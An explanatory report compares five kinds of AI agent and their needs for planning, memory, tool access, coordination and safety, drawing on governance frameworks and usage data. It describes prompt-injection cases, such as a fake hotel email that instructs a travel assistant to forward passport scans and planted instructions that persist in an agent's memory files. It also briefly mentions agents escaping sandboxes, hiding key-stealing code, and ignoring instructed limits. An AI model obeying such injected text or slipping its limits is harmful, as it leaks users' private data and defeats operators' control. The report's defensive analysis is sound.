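# Personal, enterprise, scientific, infrastructure and creative AI agents: how their needs for planning, memory, tool access, coordination and safety differ

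## The five kinds of agent and the requirements compared

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop until it reaches a goal or something stops it. A language model on its own, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes in and produces text. A tool is any software the model can call to do more than that, such as search a mailbox, change a database record or run code. Companies and researchers now build agents for personal errands, office work, laboratory research, maintaining computer systems, and making films and music. These agents share a basic design but have to meet quite different requirements.

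The word "agent" has looser meanings too. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on tools in a loop after years of avoiding the term as jargon. OpenAI's press material from the following month, collected by Willison (2025), mentions neither tools nor a loop and requires only that the work be done independently on the user's behalf. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it makes its own plans, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person who acts. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, set a stricter definition, under which an agent must keep information between interactions and be free to act without approval of each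 step. The loop definition is useful here because it includes assistants that ask before every action, which the *ASTELD* definition excludes, and how often an agent should ask is one of the main points on which deployments differ.

### The agent loop

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, divides the agent loop into a model, memory, tools, checks and an environment. On each pass, the agent receives an observation *o* from the environment and retrieves relevant material *m* from memory. The model then proposes an action *a*, drawn from π(*a* | *o*, *m*), the probability of each possible action given the observation and the retrieved material. The checks accept, correct or reject the proposal. If it passes, the tool runs and changes the environment, the agent stores the result in memory, and the next pass begins. In a refund case, the observation is the customer's message, the retrieved material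 is the order and the shop's policy, and the proposed action might be a payment of €40. Because the model samples its action, the same message can lead to a different action another time.

The model only writes the request for a payment. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, carries it out. According to United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), the harness covers the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and resumes interrupted work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly separates model, harness, tools and environment, and points out that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. The same agent also has access to different data, with different stakes, on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

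Every loop needs a stopping rule. The model's assessment of whether it has reached the goal can be wrong, so builders add external limits. Xu lists caps on time, tool calls and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). A person can also halt the run. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a case study of an agent that Cyber Sierra built to fill in security questionnaires. Two automatic reviewers score each draft, and the system ends the run if the draft has not satisfied both within three rounds.

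### Five categories and their limits

Two questions sort agents into the five categories: for whom does the agent act, and what does it change?

| Category | Acts for | Changes | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A person or household | Their messages, calendar, bookings and money | Booking a family trip from an inbox |
| Enterprise | An organisation | Business records and dealings with customers, staff and suppliers | Settling a customer's refund |
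| Scientific | A researcher or research group | A body of evidence: hypotheses, data, analyses, sometimes physical experiments | Screening battery electrolytes, the materials that carry charged particles between a battery's electrodes |
| Infrastructure | The operator of a technical system | Running systems on which other people depend | Restoring a failed web service |
| Creative | An artist, studio or client | A work meant for an audience | Making a two-minute animated film |

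Both questions are needed. The same refund can involve a personal agent, which claims it for the shopper, and an enterprise agent, which decides the claim for the retailer. A retailer may own both the refund records and the servers that hold them, but a wrong refund affects one account, while a wrong server setting can take the shop offline for everybody.

The division into five kinds is a convenience, since the field lacks a common classification scheme, as Li and colleagues observe. They propose six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, autonomy and place of deployment. These describe a platform's design rather than its use, so OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, gets the same profile whether it plans a holiday or debugs code. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*,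 instead sort agents by environment: digital agents, agents with bodies (robots and game characters), and specialised domains including healthcare, science and finance. Even the line between personal and enterprise agents is less clear than it looks. Toner and colleagues put the personal assistant at the bottom of a scale of "corporate assistance" that rises through a factory manager to an AI that runs a whole business.

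Agents are also commonly divided by interface, autonomy or occupation. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of products, uses interface to separate chat, browser and enterprise workflow agents. This division is easy to apply, but it puts a browser agent that books trips in the same category as one that edits payroll. Dividing agents by autonomy, on a scale from L1 (the user directs each step) to L5 (the user only observes), captures how much a person is involved but not what the agent can damage. An occupational division would match AI agents to travel agents, service clerks, chemists, system administrators and animators. It suits questions about employment but works less well for safety, because the stakes can vary widely within a single occupation, such as software development.

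Coding agents are the hardest to classify because code can change almost anything. The workable rule is to class them by what their code changes. One that edits a company's application is an enterprise agent, one that alters running servers is an infrastructure agent, and one that writes the analysis for an electrolyte study is a scientific agent. In IMDA's illustration, a software engineering agent's permissions range widely, from listing folder contents, with approval needed to open a file, to browsing the web and writing, testing and deploying code. The rule still leaves some cases unclear. Where a company's systems automatically publish every accepted edit, editing the application also changes a running service, so the infrastructure requirements are safer to apply.

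One product can fall on both sides of the line. Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords by itself, needs an engineer's approval to repair failed connections between systems, and may not deploy to live systems or make security changes. It makes more sense to classify each of its tasks than to give the whole agent one label.

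### The four demands

Planning depth is the number of dependent steps that an agent must order and carry out before someone checks the work or the job ends. A refund is shallow because the agent only has to find the order, read the policy, calculate the amount and pay it. The family trip is deeper because the hotel dates depend on the flights, and the flights depend on school holidays mentioned in an old email. The film is deeper still if the agent works alone, since redesigning a character means changing every shot in which the character appears. A director who reviews the storyboard, still images and rough cut divides the work into shorter sequences of steps, as does a chemist who reviews each batch of electrolytes. Restoring the web service may take only a few steps, but each one changes the system the agent is trying to diagnose.

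Depth matters because errors accumulate. Toner and colleagues point out that if an agent has some chance of failing at each step, a longer task is less likely to succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, a five-step task succeeds about 95% of the time and a fifty-step task about 61%. This estimate is too pessimistic for a capable agent that can notice and repair some of its mistakes, and too optimistic where an early mistake makes later ones more likely. In IMDA's supply chain example, one invented inventory figure leads to a series of wrong orders.

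Memory persistence covers what an agent keeps from one session to the next, for how long, and who can read or erase it. A travel assistant is more useful if it remembers passport details, allergies and who gets carsick, possibly for years, and all of that is private. The refund agent hardly needs its own memory because the order history is in the retailer's database, and remembering one customer is a liability when talking to the next. An electrolyte project needs a lasting record of every candidate, including the failures, that colleagues can read. The film needs its approved designs and versions kept until production ends. The web service's agent risks using stale information, such as a map of servers that engineers have since replaced. Cyber Sierra had a similar problem when its questionnaire agent drew on expired policy documents. The company then labelled documents by version and expiry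 date and selected them by rule, so it didn't rely on the model to notice which had expired.

Tool permissions are the rules that say which tools an agent may call, on which data, and with whose approval. They determine its action space, meaning everything it can do with its tools. IMDA distinguishes access to isolated tools, internal systems and external services, and separates reading from writing. For the trip, an agent has to read mail, write to a calendar and pay outside companies. For the refund, it needs access to one customer's order and a payment function. Much of the electrolyte screening can consist of reading papers and running simulations, until the agent gets control of a laboratory instrument. The film agent needs image, video and sound generators and write access to the project's files, but it hardly needs permission to publish. To restore the web service, an agent must be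 able to restart programs or undo a recent change, and permissions that let it repair a server usually also let it break one. An agent that operates an ordinary browser by clicking and typing has very wide permissions, because it can do whatever the user could do there.

Multi-agent coordination divides one job among several agents that exchange messages or results. IMDA describes three common patterns: agents that work in sequence, a supervisor that calls on specialists, and a "swarm" whose members work at the same time and hand over to one another. A film could pass from a writing agent to a design agent to an animation agent. Several agents might explore different families of electrolyte in parallel. For the web service, a supervisor could consult a database specialist and a network specialist, and should stop them from changing the same setting at once. One agent is probably enough for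 the family trip. A refund also needs only one, though companies may add others with different aims. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Dividing the work lets builders give each agent fewer permissions, but agents that share context can pass sensitive details to a less secure member of the group.

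### What can assure a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee is a stated property of an agent's behaviour, together with what assures it. For example, a retailer may want its refund agent never to pay more than €100 without a person's consent. It can enforce the limit by building it into the payment tool, so that a larger request without consent fails whatever the model writes. It can test the agent on many cases and count the overpayments. Or it can supervise the agent by having an employee watch and step in. Writing "do not exceed €100" into the model's instructions does not enforce the limit. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions, and recommends controls that block the call.

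An enforced limit is the strongest of these where it applies, because it holds on every run, even when an attacker has misled the model. It works only if it is built correctly and there is no other route to the money. In IMDA's framework, the data-privacy company Terminal 3 describes how it limits a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that names the records the agent may use and the maximum transfer, and separate secure hardware blocks everything else. Such limits cannot enforce anything that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as whether a customer deserves a refund, so a €100 ceiling on each refund would still allow a thousand undeserved refunds of €40.

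Tests can cover more, such as whether the agent applies the refund policy sensibly, but they give only an estimate. An agent that overpays in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without overpaying. IMDA therefore advises testing agents repeatedly on varied data, in environments close to the real ones. Even then, the results apply only to the conditions the testers thought of and the version of the agent they tested.

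Supervision can catch problems that no rule or test covers, but supervisors can miss them too. People come to trust a system that has usually been right (automation bias), and they stop reading warnings that arrive all day (alert fatigue). Agents may also act faster than anyone can follow. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. A low rate of overruling is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the agent is good or that reviewers approve everything without looking.

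### Basic security terms

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. A fake hotel confirmation in the family's inbox might include a line telling the assistant to forward their passport scans. Li and colleagues explain that the danger becomes severe when an agent has access to private data, exposure to outside content and a way to send things out. An attacker can then use the agent to do things the attacker has no authority to do. An agent that books travel from an inbox needs all three, whereas one that runs electrolyte simulations on a closed set of papers may have only the private data.

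Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its current task needs. The refund agent should see one customer's order, not the whole customer table. IMDA adds, as a rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's actions cannot affect real systems. It works well for simulation code and draft animation, but an agent fixing the failed web service can only use it to rehearse, because the repair itself has to happen on the real system.

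At an approval gate, the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. The stop can be an enforced limit, but the person's decision is a form of supervision and can fail in the same ways. IMDA recommends gates before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. Too many gates tire reviewers, so Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's cases, can read files freely by default but needs approval to edit them or run commands.

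The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, about a year later (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). A "server" offers tools, such as a search of an airline's flights, and a "client" inside the agent's application calls them. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though this is not a count of people or working agents. The version released that month lets a tool pause mid-call to ask the user for confirmation, which the database company Supabase plans to use before a query that would delete data.

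The Model Context Protocol specification requires an application to get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Whether a family's travel assistant asks before it pays therefore depends on the company that built it.

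## Theory: how autonomy, access and reversibility set the requirements

Designers can work out what an agent needs in two main ways. They can start from its use and consider what can go wrong in a field such as retail, chemistry or film-making. Or they can start from properties, such as how independently the agent acts and what it can change, and apply the same requirements wherever those properties occur. For the refund agent, the first method would begin with consumer law and the shop's refund policy, and the second with the fact that the agent pays out money without asking anyone.

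### Starting from the use

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call the first method domain-specific regulation. Driverless cars have to put road safety first, customer service agents have to treat people fairly and describe company policy accurately, and classroom assistants may need stronger protection against content that harms children.

The best argument for this method is that what an agent is used for determines what counts as harm. You couldn't tell from an agent's independence or power that a film needs the rights to its music, or that a chemist needs a record of the electrolytes that failed. Established fields also have laws, professional standards and people who can recognise a mistake. For example, a retailer's head of customer service can judge a refund decision without knowing anything about language models.

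The method works less well when agents in the same field differ greatly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses with one that administers treatment through connected devices. Rules strict enough for the agents that act would needlessly burden those that only advise.

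### Levels of autonomy

The simplest property-based method uses autonomy alone. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user. They illustrate five levels with a single request, for a report on generative AI use in the United States, and keep the model and tools constant.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
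|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help with single steps, such as summarising a page |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but cannot edit the work directly |
| L4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

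Because the levels differ only in the user's role, a very capable model can run at L1 and a weak one at L5. Autonomy is also separate from access. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and very little power. Feng and colleagues think L1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and L4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions. Most refunds fit the L4 description.

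An agent's autonomy level is harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent alone on a set of tasks, then increasing a user's help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But a weak agent built for L5 would fail alone and receive a lower level, so the test partly measures ability, which their definition excludes. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead score the code that runs an agent for impact and oversight. This is cheaper and safer because nobody has to run the agent, but the code alone is not enough to predict how a person and an agent will interact.

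### Profiles of the five tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents by four properties, each scored from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy depends on both how much an agent can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals and the difficulty of balancing them. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do. They give a Waymo driverless car 2 for generality and 4 for the other three properties. With tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 4 for goal complexity and 3 for the rest.

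More autonomy requires closer monitoring and a way to override the agent, and more efficacy requires stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to verify that an agent did what its user wanted. A general agent can spread a problem from one field to another, so the rules of a single sector may not be enough.

The five example tasks might score roughly as follows.

| Task and setting | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
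|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family trip, with approval before payments | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Refunds below €100 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Electrolyte screening by simulation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Web service repair, with approval before changes | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Film drafts, with a director's review at each stage | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The efficacy scores are partly guesswork. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments that an agent affects only through people, and physical environments. A bank payment or a server restart fits none of these well, so the table lists both as physical because they take effect directly.

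The profiles separate tasks that a single autonomy level would group together. Refunds and electrolyte screening both score 4 for autonomy. A refund has a simple goal, so the retailer can test the agent against past decisions. The electrolyte agent can safely run overnight because it changes so little, but its ranking of candidates may take a chemist weeks to verify.

The four properties in the profiles also don't directly record what an agent may read. For example, the trip and the refund have the same efficacy score, although only the travel assistant can open a family's passport scans.

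Two agents in the same category can need different limits. If the electrolyte agent gets control of an instrument that mixes real chemicals, its efficacy rises from 2 to 4 with no change to the model or the research question. It then needs limits on substances and temperatures, and someone nearby who can stop it.

Personal agents also differ in where they run and how they are isolated. Li and colleagues compare OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source personal agent. OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own device and relies on approval prompts and later patches for security. Hermes usually runs on a separate server and can isolate its commands in containers, a type of sandbox. OpenClaw users have to add some of that isolation themselves. Microsoft's security staff recommend using a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) and accounts with few privileges.

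### Two frameworks that combine use and properties

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with Capgemini, combines the two methods in a profile with seven entries: function, breadth of role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Authority means the actions an agent may take and the systems it may access, so it covers the passport scans. The use case is one of the entries that together guide testing, risk assessment and oversight.

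The scrutiny an agent needs depends on its authority as well as its autonomy. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, compares a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority, with a personal assistant. The assistant needs much more scrutiny because it may reach sensitive data on several platforms and act for its user. This would be true even if it asked before every action, which would make it less autonomous than the vacuum cleaner. The Forum's 2026 follow-up, *A Playbook for Trusted Adoption, Authorization and Scaling*, turns company policy into a specific mandate for each deployment.

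MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says an organisation should first select a suitable use for an agent and then limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data. The organisation should also set points for human approval, test the agent, restrict it to approved services, and train its users. The use therefore affects whether to deploy an agent at all, and the properties of that use determine how tightly to restrict it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the May 2026 update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias.

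Both frameworks draw on practitioners' experience, which the Forum gathered through workshops and interviews and IMDA through feedback from government agencies and businesses. This makes them good sources on what practitioners consider prudent, but it doesn't show that the recommended limits reduce harm. A designer still has to decide how often to check an agent and which actions need approval, and two short calculations help with those decisions.

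### How errors accumulate

If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent would complete about 90% of ten-step tasks, 50% of 69-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks. To complete 90% of hundred-step tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time, a tenth of the error rate at 99%.

Checks can provide that improvement without a better model. If they catch and repair 90% of errors, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. A hundred steps then all succeed with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A film can therefore take hundreds of steps as long as the director finds most mistakes before the next stage depends on them.

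Checks can also introduce errors. If the same check spoils one correct step in 200, the success rate over a hundred steps drops from 90% to about 55%. Feng and colleagues point out that when the material is too complex for users to follow, their involvement may also add mistakes that the agent would have avoided.

The formula fails when errors are correlated. In an extreme case, an agent misreads its instructions in 1% of runs and gets every step of those runs wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99%. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the hundred-step task succeeds in 99% of runs instead of the 37% the formula gives. The failures are harder to spot because every part of the work is consistent with the same misreading.

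Correlated errors do more damage when the agent and its checker share a weakness. A second copy of a model may misread an electrolyte paper the same way the first did. If the checker catches only half of the errors, a hundred steps succeed about 61% of the time, even if it never turns a correct step into an error. A laboratory measurement or a bank record is usually a better check than a second copy of the model, because its errors have a different source.

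Self-correction raises the success rate above *p*ⁿ only if the agent has some sign that it made a mistake and can repair it. A program crash is such a sign, but a plausible, incorrect ranking of electrolytes may not provide one. An agent that emails the wrong person cannot undo the mistake once that person has read the message.

### Expected loss and reversibility

Success rates treat every failure alike. Expected loss also accounts for how bad a mistake is and how much of the damage will remain:

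expected loss = chance of a wrong action × harm × share that cannot be recovered

The figures below are invented. They compare an infrastructure agent that changes a live payment server with a creative agent that redraws a scene and later publishes the finished film.

| Action | Chance of error | Harm | Share not recoverable | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the payment server | 0.5% | €200,000 | 60% | €600 |
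| Redrawing a scene | 20% | €500 | 5% | €5 |
| Publishing the film | 2% | €50,000 | 90% | €900 |

Engineers can undo the server agent's change, but some customers who couldn't pay during the outage will have gone elsewhere. When the creative agent redraws a scene badly, the earlier version is still on file, so the mistake wastes only a little time and computing. The creative agent makes mistakes forty times as often as the server agent, but its expected loss is less than a hundredth as large.

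Suppose an approval costs €20 of staff time and prevents 80% of the expected loss. It saves €480 per server change but only €4 per scene, so it is worth its cost for server changes but not for scenes. Requiring approval before a film is published saves €720, because people may copy the film before the studio can withdraw it. The same creative agent can therefore need free access to its drafts and a strict limit on release.

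Limiting how much an agent can affect may work as well as approval. If the server agent first tries each change on 5% of the servers, and stops when something fails, the harm might fall to €10,000 and the expected loss to €30. An approval that costs €20 would then save only €24. Testing on a few servers first also avoids waiting for an engineer, which matters when the service is already down.

However, the average loss does not show how large a single loss could be. A company that can absorb a thousand losses of €600 may not survive one loss of €600,000. The company may also fail to count harm to its customers, who did not agree to take the risk. And the chance of error covers only accidents, whereas an attacker will look for the most damaging action available and try to make the agent take it.

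### Private data, outside text and outward action

Such an attacker gains most from an agent that can access private data, read outside text and act externally. This combination makes the travel assistant vulnerable to a fake hotel confirmation. Li and colleagues report that it is sometimes called the "lethal trifecta". The underlying weakness is that a model receives instructions and ordinary content as text in the same context and cannot reliably tell them apart.

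Removing any one of the three parts stops the theft of the passport scans. Without outside text, the attacker can't reach the agent. Without private data, the agent has nothing confidential to leak, and without outward action, it can't send the scans out. This works even if the model obeys some malicious instructions, which matters because an attacker can keep trying. If an agent obeyed 1% of malicious messages, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent a hundred would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

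In practice, the parts are not always easy to remove. Even an agent that only opens web pages can send private data to a site's owner by including it in the address. Memory can combine parts that arrive at different times. Li and colleagues describe how a malicious add-on could alter files that OpenClaw reloads whenever it starts, so that an instruction planted in one session takes effect in a later one. Several agents can also recreate the combination together, for example when one reads web pages and passes messages to another that can open the mailbox.

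The refund agent also has all three parts, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends replies. But if least privilege limits it to the order of the customer who is writing, an attacker who deceives it learns little new. A personal assistant's access is harder to divide this way, because its usefulness depends on combining one person's mail, calendar and payments.

An agent with no access to private data can still do harm. For example, an agent that repairs servers reads logs, which often contain text that visitors typed. If it obeys an instruction hidden in that text, it could shut down the service. Removing private data prevents a leak, but the operator still needs to limit what the agent can change.

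### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conclude that fully autonomous agents should not be built. For *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they collected claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and considered how giving agents more control would affect each one. Efficiency and usefulness could improve, though with new risks. They expect the risks to privacy, safety and security to keep growing as people hand over control.

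Their security argument depends on what an agent can run. At their lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions exist and can, for example, block messages to third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create ways of acting that its developers never considered. They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

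The missile case is good evidence for keeping people in charge of rare and catastrophic decisions, but it is much less relevant to an agent that handles small refunds at night. The comparison of values is also a reasoned interpretation of other people's claims, and does not measure how often harm occurs at each level.

Feng and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has. Developers can build a highly capable agent that still consults its user, so better models do not make full autonomy inevitable. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for closed environments and for work where human involvement makes the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise reject full autonomy unless the agent's effects are fully contained, its capabilities are limited and its behaviour reliably follows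 human aims.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from two meanings of "fully autonomous". Mitchell and colleagues use it for a system that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, while Feng and colleagues use it for one whose user can only watch it or switch it off. An electrolyte agent that writes simulation code overnight in a secure sandbox could be L5 under Feng's definition but not fully autonomous under Mitchell's. Both groups could accept this agent if it stays inside the sandbox, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about capable agents escaping such confinement.

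Users may also undo the developer's choice. OpenClaw's designers intended it to ask before each action, but Li and colleagues report that many users select "allow always", which lets it complete whole tasks alone. A developer who relies on approval has to make the approval requests tolerable, and should enforce the most important limits so that users cannot remove them with one click.

### Predictions for the five categories

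The main concern with personal agents is that they can combine access to private data, exposure to outside text, and the ability to send data or money to others. Many ordinary errands require the first two, so the third is usually the easiest to restrict. The most important guarantee should therefore be an enforced rule that the agent cannot send private data or money to a new recipient without the user's consent. This prediction would be wrong if most real harm came from misunderstood requests.

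Enterprise agents repeat small actions many times for people with different levels of authority. Theory predicts that they most need enforced limits tied to the current case and to the authority of the person they serve, with an audit trail for decisions that no exact rule can cover. An agent that stays within its permissions can still treat customers unfairly, so tests of its judgement would be the next priority.

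A scientific agent may work through many steps and produce a wrong answer that looks right. Its users should therefore need a guarantee that something independent of the model has checked each important result and that the record includes failed attempts. Physical limits would take priority once the agent controls an instrument.

Infrastructure agents should above all guarantee that each change affects only a small part of the system at first and that operators can undo it quickly. Human approval should matter less, at least for routine repairs, because waiting for it prolongs an outage. This ranking would be less convincing if studies found that approval prevented many serious failures that staged changes and rollback had missed.

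Creative agents can make many mistakes in drafts that do little harm, so the theory predicts that their main safeguard will be at release, when a person approves publication and can see where the material came from. This is the least certain of the five predictions because expected loss works best for damage that can be given a monetary value, and an artist may object more to losing control of the work than to any mistake the agent makes in it.

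## Usage records: what deployed agents do and what they can reach

These predictions depend partly on how people use agents, such as how often an agent does something it cannot undo and how often anyone is watching. Companies that run agents can measure some of this from their own logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests to use a tool, such as one database search. The calls came from the company's public API, the interface that thousands of businesses use to connect their software to Claude. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could do substantial harm. The autonomy score describes how independently the agent seems to be acting at that moment, so it does not correspond to the L1 to L5 scale.

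### Safeguards and human involvement

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes identified a person where there was none. For example, a message that an agent is moderating can look like an instruction from someone supervising it. The labels may also miss some oversight, because a business can review an agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view.

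Human involvement was less common on harder tasks, falling from 87% of calls for the simplest, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set them harder tasks.

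Anthropic can follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own coding agent. New users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between starting and next stopping), compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work, although experienced users may also interrupt more because their tasks are harder. Monitoring is relatively easy in software, where a user can run the program to see whether it works, but would be much harder with a ranking of electrolytes.

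Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches. In 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting, so approval gates account for only a small part of its consultation with users.

### Risk and autonomy in different kinds of work

Anthropic grouped similar calls into clusters and listed some clusters with especially high average risk or autonomy. It did not use this report's five categories, so the second column below is an interpretation.

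| Cluster of calls | Closest category | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | Scientific | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | Enterprise | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | Infrastructure | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | Personal or enterprise | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | Personal or enterprise | 1.7 | 7.6 |
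| Watching email and alerting operators to urgent messages | Enterprise | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Checking the health of a computer system | Infrastructure | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The laboratory and medical agents took riskier actions under fairly close direction, while the monitoring agents ran with almost no human direction. This roughly matches the recommendation from theory, since checking a system's health changes very little. The two infrastructure clusters also show that a single autonomy setting would be too crude for that category, since agents had much more freedom to watch a live system than to change it.

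The trading score is harder to accept, because a bad cryptocurrency trade can lose money permanently. Anthropic does not know whether the trades were real. It is also unsure about the riskiest cluster listed, in which agents hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software (risk 6.0, autonomy 8.0), and believes many such calls came from security tests. Creative work does not appear among the listed clusters, perhaps because most creative agents only make drafts, or because Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few customers or calls.

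### From single calls to whole tasks

Even if few tool calls are irreversible, many tasks may include one. The dataset *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on the software-hosting site GitHub, an average of 45.6 per session. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and occurred independently, a 46-call session would have about a 31% chance of including at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to be concentrated in certain deployments, such as those that email customers. Anthropic cannot measure it from its sample because it cannot link API calls into sessions.

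Sampling by call also gives more weight to long jobs. If a refund took four calls and a coding job took 46, and agents completed equal numbers of each, coding would account for 92% of the calls. This probably explains part of why software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, while no other field exceeded a few percent.

### What agents' tools can reach

Call logs record what agents have done, but their tools may let them do much more. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) estimated what agents could do from the tools offered by public MCP servers. Stein started with 73,338 possible servers and removed duplicates, unpopular projects and entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, collected between November 2024 and February 2026.

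Stein divided the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read information, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and simulations, analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the labels. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with its labels 81% of the time.

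Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Tools for controlling browsers and computers drove much of the increase. Stein calls these general-purpose because they give an agent access to an unconstrained environment, where it can do many things the tools' makers did not specify. General-purpose tools made up 14% of all tools and 45% of downloads over the whole period, and their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%. The general-purpose label is less reliable than the label for direct effect, since human checkers agreed with the model on 72% of servers.

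The increase makes least privilege harder to apply. A company can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but blocking a travel assistant's browser to prevent payments would also stop it from opening timetables. Stein found that 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that could act as well as read.

The number of servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools grew at about the same rate as the rest. Stein also found a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse than many other payments.

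Most action tools served occupations with medium stakes, such as computer administration, though finance had unusually many for high-stakes work. These ratings measure the stakes of the occupation, not of each tool's actions. Medical tools in the census, for instance, typically processed images rather than authorising prescriptions.

All these download figures only roughly measure use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records. A download usually means someone has installed a server, and the count is the same whether the agent then calls it once or a thousand times. Stein also treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a mail server has four tools for reading messages and one for sending them, installing it adds four uses to perception and one to action, even if the agent mostly sends mail.

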